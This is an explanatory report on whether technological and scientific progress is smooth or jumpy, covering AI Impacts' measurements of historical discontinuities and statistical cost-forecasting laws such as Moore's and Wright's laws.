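# Smooth trends and sudden jumps in forecasting scientific progress

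## What it means for progress to be smooth or to jump

Forecasters of science and technology usually work with capability metrics, which are numbers that track how well a field can do something. Examples include the cost of sequencing a genome and the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electric current without resistance. Some metrics improve by roughly the same percentage every year for decades, while others barely change for a long time and then jump. Historians, biologists and economists have argued since the 1960s over which pattern is normal. A forecast that extends a past trend can miss by decades if it assumes the wrong one.

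### Frontiers and logarithmic scales

Most attempts in any field fall short of the best earlier result, so forecasters follow the frontier, the best value anyone has reached so far. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) define the frontier after n attempts at a task as the maximum of x_1, x_2, …, x_n, where x_n is the performance of the n-th attempt. The frontier never falls, and it rises only when an attempt improves on it. Such an attempt is called a record.

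M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked electronic components through about 1.74 million catalogue entries. One mistyped entry could set a false record that no real product would break, so they used each year's 99th percentile instead of the best product. They defined the frontier as the highest such value to date. For attributes where less is better, they used the 1st percentile and the lowest value to date.

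The table below gives four invented histories of one metric, the number of samples that the best laboratory machine can process in a day.

| Year | Steady trend | Level jump | Slope change | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 15 | 80 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 20 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 | 900 |
| 25 | 320 | 1,280 | 20,480 | 990 |
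| 30 | 640 | 2,560 | 163,840 | 1,000 |

In the steady column the machine doubles its output every five years, which is about 15% growth a year. On an ordinary graph the line lies almost flat and then shoots upward, because the first five years add 10 samples a day and the last five add 320. Growth seems to speed up, but the percentage rate never changes. On a logarithmic scale equal multiplications take up equal distances, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 320 to 640, and constant percentage growth is a straight line. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, plots British and American income per head since 1800 on a logarithmic scale, and the long, fairly steady climb is far easier to see than the wobbles along it.

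### Four shapes

A steady trend is that straight line. A level jump raises the line without changing its slope. In the table, a machine introduced in year 15 processes 320 samples a day, when the earlier trend would have given 80. That is two doublings above the trend, and each doubling takes five years, so the machine arrives ten years early. Afterwards, output still doubles every five years.

A slope change alters the growth rate without necessarily causing a jump. In that column, a lasting improvement, perhaps a new design or a larger research budget, takes effect after year 10, and output then grows eightfold every five years, or about 52% a year. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as one approach nears its limit, here 1,000 samples a day. Further progress then requires a different approach.

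A forecaster in year 15 with one reading every five years would have the same readings, 10, 20, 40 and 320, in all three columns that depart from the steady trend. The right forecast for year 30 would be 2,560, 163,840 or 1,000, depending on which of the three histories is under way.

Ignoring a level jump leaves a forecast off by a constant factor, while mistaking a change in slope for a level jump produces an error that keeps growing. Suppose progress jumped in year 15 and then returned to its old rate. If the forecaster keeps the old line, the forecast is four times too low in year 20 and still four times too low in year 30. Correcting the starting point once fixes every later forecast. Suppose instead that the slope changed and the forecaster treats the surprise as a one-off jump. The forecast is four times too low by year 20, sixteen times by year 25 and sixty-four times by year 30.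 Updating the starting point helps only briefly, because the error grows again until the forecaster corrects the rate.

Even a modest disagreement about the rate of progress becomes large over time. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the density of computer chips doubles at a regular interval, has several versions with different intervals. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) calculated in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that a technology that doubles every 18 months improves about 100-fold in ten years, while one that doubles every year improves more than 1,000-fold. Neither path includes a sudden jump, so forecasters should worry at least as much about an undramatic change in rate as about a jump.

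### How the measurement decides what looks like a jump

The two histories look alike in readings taken every five years, so yearly readings would have spared the forecaster in year 15 much of the trouble. From year 11 to year 15, the machine in the level-jump column processes roughly 46, 53, 61, 70 and then 320 samples a day, while the machine in the slope-change column processes 61, 92, 139, 211 and 320.

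Coarser sampling hides jumps. In the level-jump column, readings taken once a decade show output rising fourfold, then sixteenfold, then fourfold, which looks like one fast decade. Readings at only the start and end show 256-fold growth in thirty years, or about 20% a year, with no sign of a break. M'Hamdi and Jeong point out that a long-run growth rate cannot distinguish many small gains from one concentrated gain of the same total. In their component data, across 29 capabilities that they examined closely, 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance (a rise of more than about 26% in the frontier between readings) lasted a single year. A ten-year average would make most of those episodes look like gradual growth.

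Finer sampling has the opposite effect and makes smooth progress look jumpy. A frontier moves only when somebody sets a record, so on a fine enough time scale even a smooth trend is a series of steps. "Jumpy" therefore means little until an analyst has fixed a time interval and a size of jump. For this reason, this report defines a level jump as an advance far above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. The research group AI Impacts has measured jumps in years of earlier progress.

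Whether progress looks smooth also depends on how time is measured. Yin and Wang count attempts, while M'Hamdi and Jeong count calendar years. If researchers suddenly make ten times as many attempts per year, a long run of attempts without progress may last only a few months.

The choice of metric has perhaps the largest effect on whether progress looks smooth or sudden. Sood and colleagues recount that makers of bulky cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on screen resolution until liquid-crystal monitors introduced compactness as another measure of performance. A chart of resolution would miss much of what buyers gained. England acquired windmills, the printing press and the compound microscope between the Middle Ages and 1680, yet the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences finds no persistent growth in English income per head over that period. A scribe would have had good reason to see the printing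 press as a leap, even though a record of national income would not have shown one.

### Where the dispute comes from

The modern argument begins with Thomas Kuhn, who rejected the idea that science progresses only by accumulating facts in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, scientists spend most of their time on normal research within a paradigm, a shared achievement that supplies model problems and solutions. This research is cumulative. Occasionally, though, results that do not fit the paradigm pile up until the community loses confidence in it and adopts an incompatible replacement. Kuhn called these replacements revolutions and defined them as "non-cumulative developmental episodes".

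Kuhn's revolutions are changes of concept, and they need not appear as jumps in any metric. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the universe in place of the earth, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, his system predicted planetary positions no more accurately than Ptolemy's. A graph of astronomical accuracy would not have shown the change. Kuhn also allowed that a revolution may look like ordinary development from outside the affected field. Astronomers could accept X-rays as one more addition to knowledge, but for physicists who worked on radiation, the discovery broke the rules of their subject.

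Ten years later, the palaeontologists Eldredge and Gould cited Kuhn and made a similar case about the history of life in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972). Darwin had expected species to change slowly and evenly. Fossils often switch abruptly from one form to the next, and Darwin blamed the missing intermediates on gaps in the record. Eldredge and Gould argued that many of the breaks are real. New species arise quickly, in small populations cut off at the edge of the ancestral range, so a geologist who digs where the ancestors lived should not expect to find a graded series. In their account, species stay stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of change. They also made a point that applies to forecasting, that blaming every break on missing data makes the gradual picture almost impossible to refute.

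In 1986, the management scholars Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson applied the idea to industry. They described eras of incremental improvement interrupted by technological discontinuities, some of which build on established firms' existing skills while others require new ones. Analysts now use "punctuated progress" to describe a metric that changes little for long periods and improves greatly in short bursts.

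Mokyr (1990), in *Punctuated equilibria and technological progress*, applied a phrase from palaeontology to economic history. His work that year distinguished macro inventions, which are radical breaks that open new possibilities, from micro inventions, which are small refinements that make a new technique profitable. The windmill, the printing press and the weight-driven clock were macro inventions. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' summary of the argument, nobody understood such devices well enough to keep refining them, so progress levelled off after each one.

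Basalla (2014), in *Continuity and Discontinuity*, a chapter first printed in 1988, rejected the popular story in which lone geniuses produce machines that owe little to the past. Basalla also suspected that more scholarly versions of this discontinuous view took their idea of dramatic change from the supposed revolutions of science. On the gradualist account, invention is a social process in which many people recombine existing devices and make minor improvements. Gradualists often cite the steam engine, because Thomas Newcomen's steam pump preceded James Watt's engine by some sixty years.

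The fact that new machines build on earlier ones is a good argument against the idea of the heroic inventor, but a weaker one against jumps. A machine built entirely from familiar parts can still perform four times better than anything before it, and whether it does has to be measured. People disagree about jumps partly because they have measured different things or have not measured anything.

Measurement changed the debate most in the case of the Industrial Revolution, and Mokyr (1998), in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, compared that controversy to the one over leaps in evolution. Older accounts treated late eighteenth-century Britain as a sharp break. Economic historians then compiled growth figures for the period and found them surprisingly low by modern standards, and some concluded that there was hardly any revolution left to explain. Of the four shapes, Britain's income fits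 a slope change rather than a large level jump. Growth quickened from the late seventeenth century and, unusually, kept going. Today most industrial countries average 1–2% a year, enough to double income every 35 to 70 years. Holland also grew richer during its Golden Age, commonly dated from 1588 to 1672, but its growth faded. A Dutch observer in 1650 and a British one in 1800 could each have pointed to a long run of improvement, though only Britain's growth rate had changed lastingly.

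Sood and colleagues judged in 2012 that research had not settled whether technology evolves smoothly or irregularly. Larger datasets, including the 6.8 million attempts that Yin and Wang analysed, have since allowed more precise tests.

### Two practical questions

The old dispute over whether progress is smooth or jumps now matters for forecasting the fields that AI depends on, chiefly chips, algorithms and electricity supply. Forecasters can extend past trends in these fields, but they need to know how long current rates of progress will last, how often jumps have interrupted such trends before, and what keeps a trend going. Gordon Moore himself suggested that chip makers invested heavily in a race to reach the performance that Moore's law predicted, which makes the trend partly a target that people can abandon.

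The other question concerns fields that AI may speed up, such as neuroscience, biology and materials science. The past record in these fields comes mostly from a time when AI did little of the work, so extending it assumes that AI won't change the pace. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that AI could strengthen the feedback between science and applied technology and, given suitable regulation and a receptive society, might bring faster progress, which would be a change in slope. A single excellent tool might instead produce ten years of progress at once and then leave the field moving at its old pace, or it might reach the limit of what one approach can do. Forecasters will have to choose among these possibilities early, with about as many readings as the forecaster had in year 15.

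## Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for level jumps because its researchers thought the frequency of past jumps in other fields would give them a starting estimate of how likely AI was to improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of a message across the Atlantic. The researchers measured every advance by its jump size in years, which is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that the advance delivered at once.

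### From a suggestion to a trend

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, private conversations and a bounty on the group's website. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They never started or never finished work on around fifty, and they dropped many for lack of data.

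Progress in any technology can be measured in several ways. A new cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, might raise the pounds of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or change the number of injuries. The researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. They excluded metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

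Next they estimated the earlier rate of progress for each new record from the records before it. They assumed a constant yearly amount or percentage unless the data very clearly followed some other curve, and leaned towards the percentage in doubtful cases. They used the average rate between the first and last records of the period they had chosen. If progress seemed to speed up, they still compared the next two records with the old rate, and switched to the faster one only at the third.

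### Converting an advance into years

Suppose a metric had been rising by two units a year when it reached 600 five years ago, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump size is 95 years. Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a metric that stands still for a century and then gains a century's worth of expected progress at once has a jump size of zero.

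For a metric that grows by a percentage, the same sum uses logarithms:

jump size in years = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ (earlier yearly growth of the logarithm) − years since the last record

Explosives show the largest jump. They are usually compared by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder had a value of about 0.5 in the year 800, and by 1942 the best explosive, hexanitrobenzene, had reached about 1.85. That is growth of roughly 0.11% a year, or one doubling every 600 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had a value of about 4,500, some 2,400 times the previous record. That is a little over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds the figure to seven thousand.

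The estimate of seven thousand years depends heavily on how the researchers model the earlier trend. If they leave out gunpowder and start the trend later, the estimate falls to somewhat more than three thousand years. If they assume the trend rose by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, it rises to nearly four million. The jump is very large in every version.

The number is also large because explosives had hardly improved for a thousand years. In a field that doubles every two years, the same 2,400-fold advance would amount to about 20 years of progress, which AI Impacts would class as moderate. The scale measures an advance against its own field's earlier rate of progress, so it can't be used to rank advances in different fields by importance.

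AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. A researcher then judged whether the advance clearly broke with an established trend, and if so, called the jump robust. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of between 10 and 25 years, while two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 were jumps of over a thousand years each. The researchers suspected they were missing data on early gins, and they judged none of the three jumps robust.

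Whether a jump is labelled robust still depends on one person's judgement. The tallest known structures grew from 5 to 13 metres over about seven thousand years before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. The researchers counted that jump as robust, although very few earlier records define the trend.

### The ten large jumps

Katja Grace, who led the write-up, announced the results in a blog post, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The post gives the number of trends as 37 in its opening and 38 in its summary; the project's main page also gives 38. Ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend.

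| Event | Year | Metric | Jump size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
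| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Relative effectiveness | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

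Another 53 events caused smaller or less clear jumps. Five of these jumps were robust but moderate. The other 48 beat their extrapolated trends by at least ten years, often by more than a hundred, but those trends were too short or noisy for the results to mean much.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump, and 20 contained a jump of some kind. Large robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new records but accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% among trends that had at least one. Most progress therefore came from ordinary advances, but forecasts that ignored jumps would have missed about a seventh of it. Grace found jumps more common than she had expected, though still not that common.

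A large jump can apply only to a narrow metric. The 1858 telegraph cable was two thousand years ahead of the trend for short messages. But it took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

### Where jumps clustered, and where they failed to appear

Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts called product features, qualities that are good to have but not the main point of the product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more. Technical measures, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator, averaged one such jump. Measures closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker, averaged 0.3.

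Part of the gap comes from double counting. The researchers counted the Pyramid of Djoser three times because they tracked three overlapping records of structure height, and the 88 jumps in the dataset come from only 63 events. Grace also notes that product trends were less than twice as likely as technical ones to contain any jump.

Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that when few people are trying to improve a measure, one determined backer can get far ahead. The German army built the Paris Gun in the First World War to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It had a small payload and was accurate enough only to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* argues that people search hard for improvements in the measures they care about most,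 and there are plenty of small ones to find, so progress is smoother.

Explosives offer some support, because nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend by weight but not clearly ahead by cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and the same energy from one more atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 1946. Including each bomb's share of the wartime programme's cost raises the second figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price covers only the explosive and the nuclear price covers the whole bomb. It also lacks a long record of earlier prices, so it can't rule out a moderate jump.

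The researchers expected penicillin to have caused a jump, but they found none when they looked at syphilis, one of its main early uses. American deaths from syphilis became much rarer around the time the drug arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. Neither deaths between 1916 and 2015 nor reported cases between 1941 and 2008 show a jump of ten years. After a quick survey of the literature, Grace concluded that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug in patients who took it, but was far less unpleasant, so more people got treated. The overall burden of treatment had already been falling fast, since doctors were still giving patients mercury shortly before that earlier drug. Penicillin may well have caused a jump against infections that, unlike syphilis, had no effective treatment before it.

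Progress in computer chess was even smoother. The rating of the best program on a Swedish list rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a rating four years ahead of trend, in 2008, stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of trend, though the contest had just two earlier years of results for comparison. These were the only two AI trends in the dataset.

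### Jumps and changes of slope

Fifteen of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. In Western Europe, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour a year afterwards.

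A forecaster usually sees a jump before knowing whether the slope has changed, so it is more useful to count how many trends with jumps also changed slope. In 14 of the 20 trends with jumps, a jump came with a sharp change of slope. At most one of the 18 trends without a jump changed slope sharply. Grace concludes that a jump is a warning of more fast progress to come, but calls the finding a quick observation that someone should check.

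The method itself creates some of this overlap. If a forecaster measures the slope-change machine from the earlier table every five years, they see three doublings between years 10 and 15, instead of the one expected from the old trend. Three doublings equal 15 years of earlier progress, and only five years have passed, so the method records a ten-year jump although the trend only became steeper. Yearly measurements would show jumps of about two years, too small to count. Many of the historical series have long gaps between records, and AI Impacts kept the old rate for the first two fast records, so a change of slope could easily register as a jump or two.

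### How much depends on the curve

The SS Great Eastern is the hardest case on the list. The Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship, which was 211 metres long and seems to have weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* uses the Royal Navy's biggest battleships as a stand-in for the largest ships of all kinds, since the researchers had no long series for those. That seems fair, because three years before the Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

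If warships had grown by a constant percentage since 1637, the rate would have been about 0.4% a year, and the Great Eastern would have arrived 416 years early by tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) or 407 years early by weight. But warship growth had been speeding up. Between 1839 and 1852 the record rose from 3,104 to 3,759 tons, about 1.5% a year. At that pace the Great Eastern, at 22,990 tons, was a little under 120 years early.

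The whole series actually follows a hyperbola rather well. A hyperbola is a curve whose growth rate keeps rising until the value heads for infinity at a fixed date. AI Impacts used

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. The bottom of the fraction shrinks as the years pass and reaches zero in about 1869. Against this curve the Great Eastern's jump falls to 11 years by tonnage and 13 by weight, and none of the battleships shows a jump of more than ten years.

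The smaller figure isn't a better measure of surprise, because the curve behind it predicted ships of unlimited size by 1869. No ship launched in 1858 could have scored more than 11 years by tonnage, whatever its size. Ships also didn't grow as the curve predicted. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who checked the case separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, found that no passenger ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length until 1899, 41 years after its launch. The ship was well ahead of its time on any reading, and it lost money for years. Whether it was more than a century ahead depends on which curve is used, and nobody could have settled that choice in 1858.

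Sempere ran into the same problem with the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. It is easier to choose halvings here, because a straight line through the hours would soon have predicted negative travel times.

### Describing the past and predicting it

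Rick Korzekwa, another member of the project, pointed out that the team had been mixing two questions. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) separates the question of how progress happened from the question of how well a forecaster at the time would have predicted it. The two usually have the same answer if a clear trend led up to the jump.

A jump can look larger in hindsight than it would have to a forecaster at the time, because later data can settle what was then unclear. Steamships had been crossing the Atlantic faster and faster, but nobody could yet tell whether the trend was a straight line or a rising curve. Later voyages showed a straight line, so a historian can say that ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first non-stop flight. A forecaster of the day might reasonably have drawn the rising curve and missed by much less. Forecasters also had trouble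 learning what already existed, because records of buildings, bridges and weapons were scattered across countries. In 1945, probably nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear programmes.

A trend line is sometimes the wrong tool for forecasting. The telegraph cable of 1858 worked badly and failed after about a month. Its successor of 1866 performed about as well as any good cable of the time. That was a jump of 1,335 years of progress at the earlier rate, but a forecaster in the early 1860s would have wanted to know how soon anyone would pay for another attempt.

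AI Impacts chose to describe the past. A description is easier to reuse, and it doesn't require imagining what a forecaster in 1940 would have thought. The drawback is that AI Impacts' list of large jumps counts breaks in a record, some of which would not have surprised a well-informed observer.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once somebody knows which metric to plot, but abrupt to the people living through it. The article gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the growth rate is the same. This is a good objection to treating the smooth chess ratings as proof that nothing sudden happened. It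 is a weaker objection to the list of large jumps, because those showed up even with hindsight.

### What the rate implies

AI Impacts warns that its frequencies are upper bounds, because people proposed these trends as likely places to find jumps. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for jumps. Relying mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Sempere then assumed that a third of these would meet the AI Impacts criteria for a large and robust jump, or four in 50 (8%).

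That is a quarter of the AI Impacts figure, and the gap is consistent with the warning about selection. Both numbers are rough, though. The one-third is a guess, and "the history of aviation" covers far more than a single metric. Sempere also thinks the robustness test excludes some real jumps for lack of good data, such as the printing press. AI Impacts found a sharp fall in book prices after the press, but a similar fall had come not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment.

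The yearly rate is the most useful figure for a forecast. AI Impacts found that large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, and Sempere's sample gives roughly the same. The AI Impacts figure is an average of each trend's own rate, which can differ greatly from the rate for all the years pooled together. If one trend had a single jump in 50 years and another had one in 10,000, their rates would be 2% and 0.01%, which average to about 1%. Pooling the years would give two jumps in 10,050 years, or about 0.02%. AI Impacts also calculated a pooled rate for its real data and got about 0.02%, but thousands of poorly recorded ancient years lower that figure.

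Following 20 comparable trends for ten years gives 200 trend-years. If each trend has a 0.1% chance a year of a large robust jump, the chance of at least one such jump among them is about 18% (1 − 0.999^200). For a single trend over the same ten years, it is about 1%. The 18% falls to 4% with the pooled rate and rises to 33% with 0.2% a year, the average among trends that had jumped at least once.

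The calculation treats the trends as independent, and they often aren't. Four of the ten large events came from three related measures of speed across the Atlantic. Trends that share a cause tend to jump together, so the chance of a decade with no jump is higher than 82%, and the chance of a decade with several jumps is also higher than the calculation implies.

The word "comparable" also excludes many advances. If a metric doubles every two years, a century of progress is fifty doublings, or a factor of about a quadrillion. No single advance in a field growing this fast will count as a large jump on this scale, however much it surprises researchers in the field.

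## Forecasting from a steady trend

Large robust jumps are rare enough that a forecaster who extends a single trend by ten years will usually not encounter one. The forecast can still be badly wrong, because progress varies from year to year and nobody knows its underlying rate exactly. Researchers have measured these errors, mostly using records of product costs.

### Two laws of steady improvement

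Moore's law began as a rule about computer chips, but forecasters now use a general version for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage every year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year, and after ten years the product costs 37% of what it did at the start.

The other standard law comes from Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture in the 1930s. Under Wright's law the cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

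cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω

If ω is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, whether it takes one year or thirty. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a government can make a product cheaper by buying more of it, while under Moore's law progress depends only on time.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. They used hindcasts, which fit each law to the data up to a past date and test its predictions against what followed. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, and laws based on yearly production, on yearly and cumulative production, and on cumulative production and time.

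Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The law that combined time with cumulative production matched past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Its extra parameters had fitted the noise in each record along with the trend. For the other five laws, the square root of the error (on a logarithmic scale) grew by about 2.5% for each additional year of forecast horizon. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

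The two leading laws performed alike because production of most of these goods grew at a fairly constant percentage rate. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by 0.30 a year and ω is −0.32, the logarithm of cost falls by 0.096 a year, a steady decline of the kind Moore's law describes. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. Only products whose output suddenly speeds up or stalls can show which law is right, and the database had too few such products.

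### Treating progress as a random walk

Forecasters had usually drawn the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treated each year's departure from it as temporary. Suppose a shortage of raw material makes solar panels 15% dearer than the line predicts. On that method, the forecaster expects next year's price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that the setback lasts, and that progress continues from the new price:

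log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

A random walk with drift models the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm, and the volatility, K, is the typical size of the shocks. The forecast extends the latest cost at the average rate of the previous m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, because the costs in between cancel out.

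Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Most of the data came from the database that Nagy and colleagues had used, so the two studies are not independent. For each technology, they used every possible past year as a starting point, estimated the drift from only the five latest yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and transistors.

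If the shocks are independent from year to year, the typical error of a forecast T years ahead, in logarithms, is

K × √(T + T²/m)

The T under the root comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the expected squared error, so T years add K²T. The T²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. An average over m years is typically off by K/√m a year, and over T years this error grows to KT/√m, which adds K²T²/m to the expected squared error. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

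For a technology with a volatility of 0.15, 20 years of data and a ten-year horizon, the sum under the root is 10 + 100/20 = 15. Its square root is 3.87, and multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.58. Because e^0.58 is about 1.8, the cost will land within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast about two times in three. If the drift is −0.10, a product that costs $100 today should cost about $37 in ten years, with a likely range of $21 to $66.

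In the hindcasts, the real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks are correlated, so a good year tends to follow a good year. They let each year's shock carry over a fraction θ of the previous year's random disturbance. The typical error then becomes

K × √(A ÷ (1 + θ²)), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (T + T²/m)

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. The table shows both formulas applied to the same example.

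| Years ahead | Share of squared error from misjudged drift (independent shocks) | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 20% | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | 33% | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 | 50% | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |

The correction rests on weaker evidence than the basic formula. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the technologies' own records, the average was only 0.25, which a statistical test rejected as too small to explain the forecast errors. They instead chose 0.63 because it fitted those same errors. The higher value may partly reflect something else, such as drifts that change over time. A cautious forecaster can still use the larger expected errors, since they match how far such forecasts actually missed.

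Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, and by about as much as a constant drift would imply. If drifts had changed often, the older data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on only the latest few years would have done better. Some technologies did change slope, but not often enough to spoil the forecasts. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted.

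Technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was roughly three-quarters of the size of the drift, plus a small constant. The cost of DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83 over 13 yearly readings. Extending that trend for five years predicts a 67-fold fall in cost, and the formula for independent shocks gives that forecast a typical error of about a factor of nine.

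Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 over 33 years. They estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They present the method as a benchmark with known errors, not as the best possible one. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and found too little evidence to say whether newer methods that combine it with machine learning do better.

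### Forecasting from production

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did the same for Wright's law. They assumed that the yearly change in the logarithm of cost equals ω times the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a shock. The typical error is then

σ × √(T + (total future growth)² ÷ (sum of squared past yearly growth))

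where σ is the volatility that remains after allowing for production, and growth means the change in the logarithm of cumulative production. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the fraction reduces to T²/m and the formula is the one for Moore's law.

The formula also covers a surge in production. If cumulative production in the earlier example, with independent shocks, grows twice as fast as before over the next ten years, the expected cost falls to about 14% of today's instead of 37%. But the fraction under the root quadruples from 5 to 20, which raises the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.3. A forecast for a crash programme is more uncertain because it relies more heavily on an estimate of ω made when production was growing more slowly.

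Lafond and colleagues tested the method on 51 of the 53 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though they gave it the true future production figures. For solar panels, the two laws agreed almost exactly. Each doubling of production had cut the price by about 23%, and combining this with past growth in production gave a drift of −0.121, the same as the estimate made directly from prices.

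None of this proves that production drives costs down, because cheaper products also sell more. Wartime production is a better test, since armies order aircraft for reasons other than price. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a later study of American military products in the Second World War, led by Lafond, which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. Policy could therefore speed up progress, but by less than Wright's law alone would suggest.

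### Why trends hold

One reason is that progress in a large industry consists of many small improvements. If hundreds of teams each make a product slightly better, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the yearly total varies much less than any one team's results. Singh and colleagues also describe a common explanation for constant percentage growth, which is that new technologies combine existing ideas, so a larger stock of ideas offers more combinations. They add that the S-curves in single components or companies often do not last, because other companies or designs continue the improvement.

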